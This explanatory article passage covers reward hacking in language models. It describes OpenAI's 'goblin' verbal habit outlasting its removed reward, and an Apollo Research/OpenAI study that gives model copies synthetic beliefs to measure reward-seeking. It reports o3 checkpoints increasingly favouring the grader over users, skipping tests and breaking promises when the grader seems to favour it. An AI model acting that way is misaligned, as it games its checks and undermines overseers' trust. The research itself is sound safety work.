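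OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. In the maze, an agent that keeps learning eventually abandons a detour once the designer stops rewarding it, but a verbal habit that has entered the training data can outlast its reward because later training may continue to teach it.

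### A faulty reward and a model that seeks reward

A model can acquire any of these habits without any notion that it is being graded, because training strengthens whatever behavior happened to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult software tests and does so without reasoning about reward. They distinguish this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave well while it believes that the grader rewards good behavior, so the absence of bad habits does not rule out reward-seeking. Correcting a faulty reward may also change only such a model's beliefs about what is rewarded.

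To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders rewarded a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies then write code shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents instead gave users and OpenAI's leaders opposing preferences, the difference stayed small. In a test of honesty, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. Whether it kept the promise depended much more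 on the grader's supposed preference late in training than early on. To check the method, the researchers also tested a different model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding style, the gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.
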